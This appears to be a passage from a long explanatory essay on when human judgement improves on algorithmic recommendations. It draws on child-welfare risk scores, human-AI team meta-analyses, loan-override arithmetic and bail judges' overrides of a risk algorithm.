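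For the family, it makes no difference whether the worker detected an error or just judged the case well. It matters more to the organisation, because a worker who doesn't notice a fault won't report it, and the fault will go on affecting every case. Relying on independent judgement also takes staff time. If staff must study every file as though the tool did not exist, it saves them little work.

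The hotline is also an imperfect test of the broken-leg argument. The fault affected the figures that reached the models, but staff could still read the correct records in the database. The models were supposed to have these facts, so a worker who found them was making up for bad data. The caller's statements are closer to private information. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell how much each source contributed. A firm should let managers see the data behind a recommendation if the records made the difference, but leave decisions with the people who talk to customers if the calls did.

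The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether workers hired later would do as well. The same doubt applies to a buyer who has never planned an order without software, and to any manager who stops checking a model because it is usually right.

### The corrected score is not the truth

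The researchers treated a score as wrong if it differed from the one the models would have produced from correct data. That shows whether the tool worked as its designers intended, but even a score calculated from perfect data is only a prediction, and it can be too low for a child in serious danger or too high for a family that needs no investigation.

One of the two models behind the score predicted repeat calls, and the other predicted removal from home. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's Department of Human Services, explains that later versions of the tool used only the second. High scores on the repeat-call model could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Some of the "understated" scores may therefore have been too low only because they underestimated the chance of another call. A worker who left such a family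 alone could have been right even though the corrected score was high.

Whether overriding the mandatory flags helped depends heavily on the benchmark. One benchmark assumes that the county should investigate every correctly flagged case. Under that assumption, staff overrode about 34% of correct flags and 43% of wrong ones. At those rates, overrides would reduce errors only if more than about 44% of flags were wrong. In a later analysis of the same hotline, only 41 of 932 flags, or about 4%, were wrong. By this standard, the overrides caused far more errors than they prevented.

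But a correct flag did not always mean that an investigation was the right choice. Staff also had to consider the allegation, the agency's resources and whether someone had recently investigated the family, so some overrides that count as false alarms were probably sensible. It's impossible to know how many, because nobody visited most of the families that staff decided not to investigate. For the same reason, the high rate of services among understated cases covers only the families that staff investigated, and not the 40% or so that they didn't.

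### The reanalysis

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied the hotline again in a longer 2022 paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They used somewhat different data, with 12,680 referrals from before the tool was introduced and 10,946 from after. The tool showed exactly the right score in only 22% of the later referrals. The score was too low in 53% and too high in 24%, although the error was often small.

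They compared referrals with the same corrected score, adjusting for the month, the kind of allegation and the worker who took the call. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher for cases with understated scores than for correctly scored ones. For example, if staff investigated half of the correctly scored cases, they would have investigated about 63% of comparable cases with understated scores. If staff had only corrected for the errors, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate.

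Error correction alone does not easily explain this result, because the staff went beyond the corrected score. The likely explanation is that the errors were not random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from other facts about the case. Cases with understated scores also seem to have been riskier than even their corrected scores indicated. Once staff investigated them, the odds that the county would offer services or reopen an old case were about 2.8 times those for comparable, correctly scored cases.

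The reanalysis therefore provides stronger evidence that staff recognised risk, but weaker evidence that they recognised errors. They investigated families who needed help more often than either the displayed or the corrected score would suggest. Staff must have had information from the call or the records that neither score reflected, which is what people who trust private information would expect.

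The missing flags fit this reading. The fault hid the flag in 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have shown one, yet staff investigated those referrals about as often as the ones where the flag appeared. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of the referrals with hidden flags still displayed fairly high scores. They also suggest that introducing the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to signs of risk in a family's history. If so, the tool could have improved decisions even when its output was wrong.

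The reanalysis also found a slight tendency towards automation bias, which means following a system's output despite available information showing it is wrong. Staff seemed more likely to investigate a case with a mistaken flag than a similar case without one, and these investigations led to services or a reopened case less often. But only 41 referrals had mistaken flags, and the increase in investigations was not statistically significant by the researchers' threshold.

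This finding is consistent with the earlier comparison of 57% and 66%. A mistaken flag can make staff more likely to investigate, even if they follow it less often than a correct one. But with so few cases, the 57% figure could easily be off by 15 percentage points in either direction. The evidence that staff could tell mistaken flags from correct ones is therefore weak, and it comes from the one part of the tool that resembles a firm's default recommendation. The evidence on understated scores covers thousands of cases, but those scores came with no instruction to act.

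### A score that left the workers more time to think

Researchers could not ethically show hotline staff false scores on purpose, but they can withhold scores from some cases at random, as *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) did in a Colorado county. Each weekday morning, teams of about six social workers, drawn from a pool of about 170, met to decide which of the latest calls to investigate. For some households, they could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would place a child in foster care. For the rest, they relied on the usual information.

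The trial covered 4,681 children. The teams didn't have to use the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they could. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to see which children came to harm. Children whose team could see the score had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups.

A later draft lowers the estimate to 21%. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result for injuries is less secure than the original figure suggests. The evidence is slightly stronger for an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, including injuries. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose team had the score, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 5% of the time.

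The way the teams improved supports the argument from private information. With the score available, they chose to investigate families at greater risk of harm, but they didn't investigate high-scoring families more often. The score came from past child-protection records, which the workers could already look up. Because it summarised a family's history, they may have had more time to consider what was new in the call. Their notes support this explanation, since workers with the score wrote more about who had custody, all the children in the household and how the latest report differed from earlier ones. The benefits also came mostly from complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes.

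A family with a long record might score 19, for example, while the call describes a minor quarrel at school. A team that decides against a visit hasn't necessarily found an error in the score. The score may accurately reflect how often families with such a record lose a child to foster care, even if the team is right that this call doesn't justify a visit. The trial shows that people can combine a model's output with facts the model lacks, but not whether they would notice if the score were wrong.

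The paper's closest evidence on overrides concerns children with the highest score, 20, whom the teams decided not to investigate. These children later had a level of harm about 0.6 standard deviations above the average when the teams could not see the score, but only about 0.1 above it when they could. Teams that saw the top score were apparently better at judging when they could safely leave a family alone. The estimate is imprecise because the group is small.

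Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had made every decision. They ranked the children by score and assumed the algorithm would investigate the top 30%, about the same share as the teams did. In many cases the algorithm and the teams without a score would have made the same choice, so the outcome was known. If only the team had investigated a child, Grimon and Mills assumed the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the algorithm. For children whom only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits.

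Under realistic assumptions, teams with the score did slightly better than this generous estimate for the algorithm, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The comparison also favored the teams, because the algorithm did not use the current allegation. It would have ignored a clear report of sexual abuse if the family had no history. The county could not reduce the need for overrides by adding the allegation to the model, because the text of the calls never reached the state servers on which the model ran. A firm may find it easier to record what its managers know, at least when the same kind of fact comes up often.

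The workers' situation also differed from that of most managers. Several workers discussed each family together, often for many minutes, and had to agree on the decision. Store and category managers also have information that their software lacks, but a manager who handles hundreds of products alone has much less time to think about each one.

### Supervisors who used the score more directly

Supervisors in Northampton County decided which child-protection cases needed closer scrutiny, which is more like a manager's job than answering a hotline is. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial there covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors had a risk score alongside the standard case records for some decisions but not others. When they had the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care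 or received services. Little changed for children at lower risk, and the agency later received fewer reports of maltreatment.

This is good evidence that the score improved supervisors' decisions, but weaker evidence about their private information. The Colorado teams improved by choosing better among families with similar scores, and they didn't investigate high-scoring families more often. In Northampton County, however, the extra help went to the children whom the model ranked highest. Supervisors could have produced that pattern by following the score, even if they knew nothing else. They may also have used the case records to decide which high-scoring children needed help most, but the overall increase is consistent with both explanations.

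New reports of maltreatment are also a flawed outcome measure, because they depend on someone noticing a problem and deciding to call. Allegheny County abandoned its model of repeat calls partly because such calls can reflect less serious matters. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found fewer signs of harm in hospital records but no clear fall in repeat calls. The drop in reports that Baron and colleagues found is still encouraging, especially alongside the extra services, but reports are a less direct measure of children's safety than injuries are.

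Both trials compared people who had a score with people who had none, so they measured what the model added to human judgement. To measure how well people catch a model's errors, researchers would have to vary whether the score was right. A retailer could do this safely by introducing errors into a few proposed orders for cheap, long-lasting goods and recording whether managers corrected them. It would also need to count how often the same managers changed unaltered orders.

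## The view that people and models do better together only under certain conditions

Recruiters who overruled a job test hired people who left sooner, while hotline workers with a faulty risk score still found many of the families who needed help. Researchers who hold the third view don't expect either result to apply everywhere. They think a manager adds value only if she and the model make some of their mistakes on different cases and someone can tell which to trust in each case. When both conditions hold, the manager and model can do better together than either would alone, which is called complementarity.

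### How much a second opinion can add

Suppose a model makes the right yes-or-no decision 80% of the time and a manager does so 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the manager is no more likely to be wrong about a case when the model is wrong. In 100 cases, on average, both will be right in 56, only the model in 24, only the manager in 14, and neither in 6. They will therefore disagree in 38 cases, and because each decision is yes or no, one of them will be right in every disagreement. Someone who always chose correctly between them would make 94 right decisions.

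Usually the manager has to choose between her own answer and the model's. If she always chooses her own, the pair gets 70 right, and if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, it gets 75. She beats the model alone only if she picks the right answer in more than 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63%. Even if she always chose correctly, she would miss some of the model's errors, because she makes the same mistake in 6 of the 20. Her hit rate therefore can't exceed 14 out of 20, or 70%.

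In practice, managers and models often get the same cases wrong. A manager who learned to forecast from the same sales history as the model will probably predict similar demand and miss the same sudden changes. The table holds the model's accuracy at 80% and the manager's at 70%, and varies the number of cases that both get wrong.

| Both wrong, out of 100 | Disagreements | Best possible result | Right picks needed to beat the model |
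|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100% | more than 60% |
| 6 (independent errors) | 38 | 94% | more than 63% |
| 12 | 26 | 88% | more than 69% |
| 20 | 10 | 80% | impossible |

In the last row, the manager misses everything the model misses. Whenever they disagree, she is wrong, so she can do no better than follow the recommendation. Her accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to what she can add. A manager who is right 65% of the time but makes different mistakes from the model could be more useful than one who is right 79% of the time but makes all of the model's mistakes.

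### What people do when they disagree with a model

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Some were dermatologists judging skin lesions, and others were online participants who looked for deepfakes or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. None of the tasks was a management decision, but the pattern of disagreement was close to that in the worked example. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. Only the AI was right in 21% of all cases, and only the person was right in 13%.

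When people and the AI disagreed, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong (the hit rate), but they also rejected the AI's answer 66% of the time if it was right (the false-alarm rate). These figures imply that they chose the correct answer in about 52% of disagreements, when they needed about 62% to match the AI. Most of their apparent skill at rejecting bad advice came from a habit of keeping their first answer.

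Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a person and the AI decide independently, and a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie if they disagree. Nobody has to judge the advice. In the worked example, a second manager with 70% accuracy would be right in 70% of the disagreements, which is above the 63% threshold, and the three together would be right in about 83% of all cases.

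Real tiebreakers did worse, evidently because they tended to err on the same cases as the AI. They sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. If their errors were independent of the AI's, those two figures would be about equal. Across the ten datasets, tiebreakers picked the right side in about 62% of disagreements, roughly enough to match the AI alone.

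Even so, the procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. That comparison comes from a simulation that recombined answers people had already given without advice. The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, which would be expensive for a shop that places hundreds of orders a day.

### The average result across experiments

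For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They calculated 370 effects from the 106 experiments in these papers and expressed each as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

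On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The comparison with people alone still matters where the law requires a human decision, but it can't justify giving managers a veto on grounds of accuracy.

The result varied with the task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and models together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of 0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, although that estimate comes from only 34 effects and could be due to chance. Most recommendations that managers receive, such as whom to interview, are closer to choosing from a fixed set of options.

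Relative skill mattered more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, less than the AI's 73%. If people's and the AI's errors on the reviews were independent, participants chose the right answer in about 60% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed, and would have needed to do so in 69% of them to match the AI.

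Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. A simpler explanation may account for part of the pattern. If people mostly keep their first answer, as they did in the ten datasets, they lose little accuracy when they are better than the model and a lot when they are worse. Under either explanation, the finding is a problem for firms, because they usually buy a model that predicts better than their staff, and people working with such a model tend to do worse than the model alone.

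The effects also vary a lot around the average, and about 98% of that variation reflects real differences rather than sampling error. The average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a particular firm. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* cites an earlier review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found that people assisted by an algorithm did best in only 16 of 53 articles.

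In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and her co-authors studied, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but with so few experiments that could easily be due to chance. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against giving people AI output and leaving the final decision to them as a general policy, but it provides almost no evidence about other arrangements.

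### Later studies and a reply

Two years later, the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the original analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, performed better alone (an effect size of 0.35).

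The similar result suggests that newer AI has not removed the problem. But only 171 of the effects included a measurement of the AI working alone, so the less favourable figure covers a small and perhaps unusual part of the research. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the work, though these experiments may also have differed in other ways.

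Some teams of people and recent AI systems do better than either would alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), such teams answered 81.7% of questions correctly, while people alone answered slightly more than a third correctly. Picking the best AI on the team for each question would have given about three quarters. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses, so participants rarely overrode the AI systems with their own knowledge. They gained mostly by recognising which answers were correct, which is easier in a quiz than in a decision about next month's stock.

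Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 meta-analysis is too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn. They re-examined its 74 studies and found that a typical one had a single session with 30 decisions, no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 studies gave such feedback in any condition. In those conditions, people and models together beat the better of the two working alone by 0.12, whereas without feedback they did worse by 0.17.

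Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is tentative. No study in the set randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so any difference may come from the tasks rather than the feedback. The argument also applies more to some managers than others, because a store manager learns within days whether a shelf went empty, while a recruiter may wait a year to see how a hire turned out.

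Another objection is that participants in some experiments have no information that the model lacks. In the hotel-review task, the person and the AI read the same text, so the person could add only a different reading of it. Hotline workers had heard a call that the model had no information about. The reply cites work by Hullman and colleagues, who point out that some experiments give participants too little information to find the right answer, even if they are perfectly rational. Experiments in which people have only the model's information can't show how much managers with private information would add, but they are a fairer test for managers who have none.

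### Sending each case to the better side

A firm can decide in advance which cases go to the manager and which go to the model, so that she doesn't have to spot wrong recommendations. Suppose 80 of 100 decisions concern ordinary products and 20 concern products on promotion. The model gets 70 of the ordinary ones right but only 10 of the promotions, or 80% overall. The manager is right 70% of the time on both. If the firm sends her the promotions and leaves the rest to the model, the model will get 70 right and she will get 14 right, or 84% overall.

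Routing works only if the firm can sort the cases accurately. Suppose its records miss half of the promotions and mislabel 10 ordinary products as promotions. The manager now handles 10 real promotions and 10 ordinary products. She makes two more correct decisions than the model would on the promotions, but nearly two fewer on the ordinary products. Overall accuracy is 80.25%, so almost all of the benefit is lost. The firm still needs to know where the model goes wrong, but routing lets it look for patterns across many past cases, which is easier than judging one case at a time.

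People seem to be bad at deciding which cases to handle themselves and which to leave to an AI. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues ran experiments in which people and an AI classified items. The AI was better than the people, and the two together beat it only when the AI passed cases to people, not when people passed cases to the AI.

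Participants delegated badly because they misjudged their own ability, not because they were reluctant to use the AI. In an earlier version of the research, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) reported that participants tried hard to follow a delegation strategy and seemed to appreciate the AI's help. A manager who doesn't know which cases she gets wrong will misjudge which ones to delegate.

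Even a manager who knows her own strengths may divide decisions between herself and the software too coarsely. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) analyses people who can't distinguish the cases within a category and so must treat them all alike. A store manager might see that the software usually does well with chilled meals and let it handle all of them, including new recipes with hardly any sales history. If she handles them all herself instead, she loses good recommendations for the established ones.

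These results favour having the model refer cases to people when its confidence is low. But that confidence reflects only the difficulties that show up in its data. If a school phones to order forty meals, the order is not in the data, so the software treats the day as an ordinary Friday and does not refer it to the manager. Relying on the model's confidence therefore sends people the cases where the data are thin or contradictory, and may miss those where their private information matters most.

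A firm also has to measure how well its managers and the model each perform. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies rules for releasing an AI's answer or passing it to an expert, with the aim of automating as much as possible while meeting the expert's standards. The paper derives the minimum human effort required for safe delegation, since experts must first evaluate some of the answers. The firm has to keep making such checks, because if it sends every promotion to the manager, it will not notice when an improved model outperforms her unless it still compares the two on some promotions. A firm could also let managers decide when to override the model and screen their overrides by predicted quality, but this too requires records of past decisions and their results.

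### Choosing recommendations for the people who will read them

Another design leaves the decision with the manager but changes what she sees. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess start from the fact that a recommendation affects the outcome only if it changes what someone does. Their algorithm can recommend hiring an applicant, recommend against it, or make no recommendation. They assume that a recommendation never pushes a manager toward the opposite decision. They can then describe her response to each applicant by what she would decide without a recommendation and whether she would comply with one.

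A recommendation to hire changes nothing if the manager would have hired the applicant anyway, and no recommendation matters if she would ignore the algorithm. The designer should therefore consider only applicants for whom a recommendation would change the manager's decision. The best recommendation for a type of applicant is the one that works best for those applicants, even if it would be wrong for most applicants of that type.

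McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea with 1,083 people recruited online, who each made hiring decisions about the same 25 invented applicants. Participants could see whether an applicant wanted to work in engineering, sales or communications. The algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Participants knew these figures and could earn a bonus for a correct decision. A perfectly rational person who knew only the job, or only the personality type, would get 76% of the decisions right.

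One version of the algorithm, called Predictive, made the most accurate recommendations it could, which meant hiring everyone except type-A applicants. Another version, called Complementary, gave the same advice except that it also recommended against hiring type-E applicants. Three of the five type-E applicants were good, so Predictive was right about them more often. But two of those three good applicants were engineers, whom participants already had good reason to hire. Only one of the other three type-E applicants was good, so Complementary was right about two of them.

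Participants without an algorithm got 69.5% of decisions right. With Predictive they got 76.2%, about the same as the algorithm alone. Complementary was less accurate than Predictive, getting only 72% right on its own, but participants who used it got 81.6%, better than either participants or the algorithm alone.

Every participant saw the same applicants, so the published figures are enough to calculate how often they caught each algorithm's errors. Predictive misjudged 6 of the 25 applicants, and participants overrode about 41% of its wrong recommendations and 13% of its right ones. Complementary misjudged 7, but participants overrode about 63% of its wrong recommendations and 11% of its right ones. Participants caught more of Complementary's errors because more of those errors concerned engineers, whom they were better at judging. Engineers accounted for four of Complementary's seven errors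 and two of Predictive's six.

This is unusually direct evidence that a person's hit rate depends on the model as well as on the person. But participants knew for certain that every engineer was good, and a chart showed them how job and personality type related to ability, which made the task easier. Real managers have to work out for themselves where their knowledge is better than the model's. Even with this help, 376 of the 961 participants who received recommendations answered at least one question about their algorithm incorrectly. Among those 376, the differences between algorithms were mostly too uncertain to interpret.

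Withholding some recommendations helped less than theory suggested. An ideal decision-maker would have made only one mistake in 25 with a version that made no recommendation for types B and C. Real participants got 80.1% right with it, statistically indistinguishable from the result with Complementary. McLaughlin and Spiess think the rule's added complexity hurt people's performance.

A firm that wanted to copy the design would first need to know where its managers go wrong without help. In the experiment, every type-D applicant whom unaided participants rejected was good, so recommending that type-D applicants be hired could only improve decisions. The right advice was harder to determine for type E, because about half of the applicants they rejected were good and about a third of those they hired were bad. It depends on how much more readily people accept a recommendation that corrects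 a mistake than one that spoils a good decision, which a firm can't learn from records of unaided decisions. Most firms would also lack outcomes for the applicants they rejected.

The alternative is to try several sets of recommendations at random and keep the recommendation that led to the best decisions for each type of applicant. In the experiment, this method would recommend hiring types D and E and rejecting type A, and would give no recommendation for B and C. Participants who received exactly those recommendations got 78.8% of decisions right, less than with Complementary. The method relies on people responding to a recommendation in the same way however the algorithm treats other applicants, and here they apparently did not. A firm would therefore have to test each complete set of recommendations on its own managers.

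## How to tell whether an override was right

To find out whether an override helped, a firm has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the manager had followed the recommendation. Often it can observe only one of these outcomes, so its records may not settle disagreements about whether overrides help.

### Fifty refused loans

Suppose a bank's model assesses 1,000 loan applicants and recommends approving 800. The manager refuses 50 of those 800 and otherwise follows the model. Of the 750 people who get a loan, 60 (8%) default. The bank never learns whether the 50 applicants she refused against the model's advice would have repaid, because it didn't lend them the money, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem.

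Suppose also that a repaid loan earns the bank €1,000 and a default costs it €9,000. A loan is then worth making if the chance of default is below 10%, so the refusals raised profit only if more than 5 of the 50 would have defaulted.

| Would-be defaulters among the 50 | Default rate if the bank had followed the model | Effect of the refusals on profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | −€50,000 |
| 4 | 8.0% | −€10,000 |
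| 5 | 8.1% | €0 |
| 10 | 8.8% | +€50,000 |
| 50 | 13.8% | +€450,000 |

The bank's records fit every row of the table equally well, from the worst case for the manager, in which she turned away 50 reliable customers, to the best, in which every one of her overrides corrected a mistake.

The default rate among the other 750 doesn't show whether the refusals were right, because it would be 8% in either case. Comparing it with a colleague's rate doesn't help much either, because a colleague with a 6% rate may have had safer applicants or refused more people. If a manager refuses the 50 applicants with the worst scores among the 800, she will probably have fewer defaults, but she is only applying the model's ranking more strictly. A fair test of her judgement would compare the default rate of her 750 borrowers with that of the 750 applicants the model ranks highest.

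The bank could try using the model's predictions in place of the missing outcomes. If the model gives each of the 50 an 8% chance of default, a sceptic will expect 4 defaults and conclude that the refusals cost €10,000. Someone who trusts the manager will reply that she refused these people because of information the model didn't have, so its predictions for them are too low. Neither can prove the other wrong from the bank's records.

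Overrides in the other direction leave more evidence. If the manager approves 20 of the 200 applicants whom the model would refuse, the bank will find out how many of those 20 repay. Her record will show her mistaken approvals but not her mistaken refusals, which may encourage her to be too cautious.

### Blocking some overrides at random

The most direct remedy is to overrule the manager at random. Each time she refuses an applicant whom the model would approve, the bank makes the loan anyway with a 50% probability. If the bank lends to 25 of the 50 applicants she refused and 5 of them default, its best estimate is that 20% of all 50 would have defaulted, twice the break-even rate. Retailers have run experiments that blocked overrides.

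The lottery makes the 25 applicants who get loans similar, on average, to the 25 who don't. But the bank must also assume that the manager keeps deciding as she did before the lottery. If she knows that half her refusals won't count, she may take less care over them, or refuse more people, hoping some refusals will stand.

Small samples also leave the result uncertain. With 5 defaults among 25 loans, the true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 41%, so the bank still couldn't be confident that the refusals saved money. In some fields the experiment would be unacceptable at any size, since a court, for example, can hardly release people whom a judge considers dangerous just to test that judgment.

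### Comparing strict and lenient deciders

When cases are assigned to managers at random, researchers can use the lenient managers' approvals to learn about the cases that strict managers refused. Suppose a bank assigns loan applications this way. Among the applicants the model would approve, one manager lends to 85%, and 7% of those borrowers default. Another manager lends to 95%, and 8% default. If the same trend continues, a manager who lent to all of them, as the model recommends, would have a default rate of about 8.5%. The bank can therefore estimate how the model would perform even though no manager followed it completely.

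The estimate depends on applicants being assigned to managers at random. If the bank gives difficult applicants to its best managers, the comparison is not valid. The estimate also assumes that the trend continues in a straight line up to 100% approval, which requires much less extrapolation when the most lenient manager approves 98% of applicants than when that manager approves 70%.

The managers must also affect defaults only through their choice of borrowers. If one of them phones customers who fall behind on payments, her low default rate will look like good selection.

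### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this method to bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. These judges decide whether to release defendants until trial. The law there allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

An algorithm gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for each kind of misconduct. It recommends detention for anyone with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. The judge sees the scores in a report that also describes the charges, the defendant's address and any concerns the pretrial officer has. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which generally lasts less than five minutes.

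The data cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The data don't show whether the defendants they detained would have missed a court date or committed a new crime if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is 98% if none of those defendants would have done so, and zero if all of them would have.

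Angelova and colleagues could narrow this range because the court's shift system assigned cases to judges more or less at random. For defendants below a given risk score, they compared each judge's release rate with the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released everyone below that score. They repeated this for a series of scores so they could compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. On this measure, a judge who differed from the algorithm only in strictness would perform as well as the algorithm.

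About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and about 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that releasing every defendant would have led to a misconduct rate of 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among those the judges released. Taken at face value, this means the defendants the judges jailed were less risky on average than the ones they released.

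The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is fairly secure. Allowing for chance, the true share of judges who did worse is probably at least 78%. In one check, the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge. Whether they assumed the best or the worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The share was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

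The other two figures are less certain. The share of judges who did worse than random could be from about 41% to 97%, and the margin of error around the 14.7% estimate includes 15.9%. The share who beat the algorithm could be from close to zero to 22%.

The evidence that judges differ in skill is better. Judges who did well in the earlier half of their cases tended to do well in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to identify which judges beat the algorithm. A firm that wanted to reserve overrides for its best managers would have the same difficulty, and a manager who records a few hundred of her own decisions may not learn much from them.

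### What the better judges did differently

To look for the source of the difference, Angelova and colleagues separated high-skill judges from the rest. They counted a judge as high-skill if the judge's estimated chance of beating the algorithm was more than 10%, so the group probably includes some judges who did worse than the algorithm. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the others' rate was 3.5 points above it.

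The better judges overrode the algorithm no less often than the others, and at similar risk scores. Years of experience, political affiliation and having a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, and one result of that strength could easily be due to chance.

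The two groups seemed to differ mainly in how they used private information. Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted the judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs, much as Goldberg did with his clinicians. The better judges outperformed the models of their own decisions, so the part of their judgement that the models couldn't predict must have contained real information about the defendants. The other judges did worse than their models, as Goldberg's clinicians had.

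Some of the private information was in the pretrial report. The weaker judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more likely than the better judges to release defendants for whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to other people, although such factors did predict misconduct.

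The weaker judges also seemed to overreact to vivid cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, even though the new defendants had nothing to do with that crime. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when they set bail, and less to race.

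Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive. The groups are small, and several of the differences are only slightly larger than those chance often produces. The better judges also relied less on cash bail and more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If those conditions prevent misconduct, they, rather than better predictions, may explain part of these judges' advantage over the algorithm.

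### What the misconduct rate leaves out

The outcome measure counts arrests, so it misses crimes the police never solve and includes arrests of innocent people. The method can't show whether a judge detains too many people, because it compares each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. The comparison also leaves out the harm that detention does to defendants, such as the loss of a job.

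Judges may also have aims that the law doesn't allow, such as sparing young defendants, and a judge who pursued one would look unskilled. Angelova and colleagues checked for this by measuring performance separately by defendants' race, age and education, and by the severity of the charge. In every subgroup at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm, so favouring one group over another is unlikely to explain the result. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps between their release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

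Managers in firms differ from these judges in ways that could make their overrides better. A branch manager may talk to a loan applicant for half an hour and hear later how the loan turned out. The judges decided from a report, and when a released defendant was arrested again, the new case usually went to a different judge. But managers' overrides are harder to score, because managers usually have broader aims than preventing one kind of bad outcome and few firms assign cases at random.

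The 90% figure therefore applies to one court and one algorithm. Even for judges, there is little other evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and found only limited evidence on when overrides improve decisions and when they worsen them.

### Doctors who knew something the score did not

A firm can also test whether a person's decisions contain information the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) develops such a test and applies it to emergency-room doctors. The test requires knowing the outcome both when the person said yes and when they said no.

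Suppose two patients are identical on every fact the model uses. A doctor admits one to hospital and sends the other home, and only one of them needed to be admitted. If doctors' decisions reflect nothing beyond the model's inputs, they are equally likely to have admitted the right patient or the wrong one. If they admit the right patient much more than half the time across many such pairs, they must be using something else.

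The test starts from the hypothesis that the decision is independent of the outcome once the model's inputs are known. A computer randomly swaps the two decisions within each pair, repeats this to create 1,000 artificial sets of decisions, and counts how many contain fewer errors than the real set. If hardly any do, the hypothesis is probably false.

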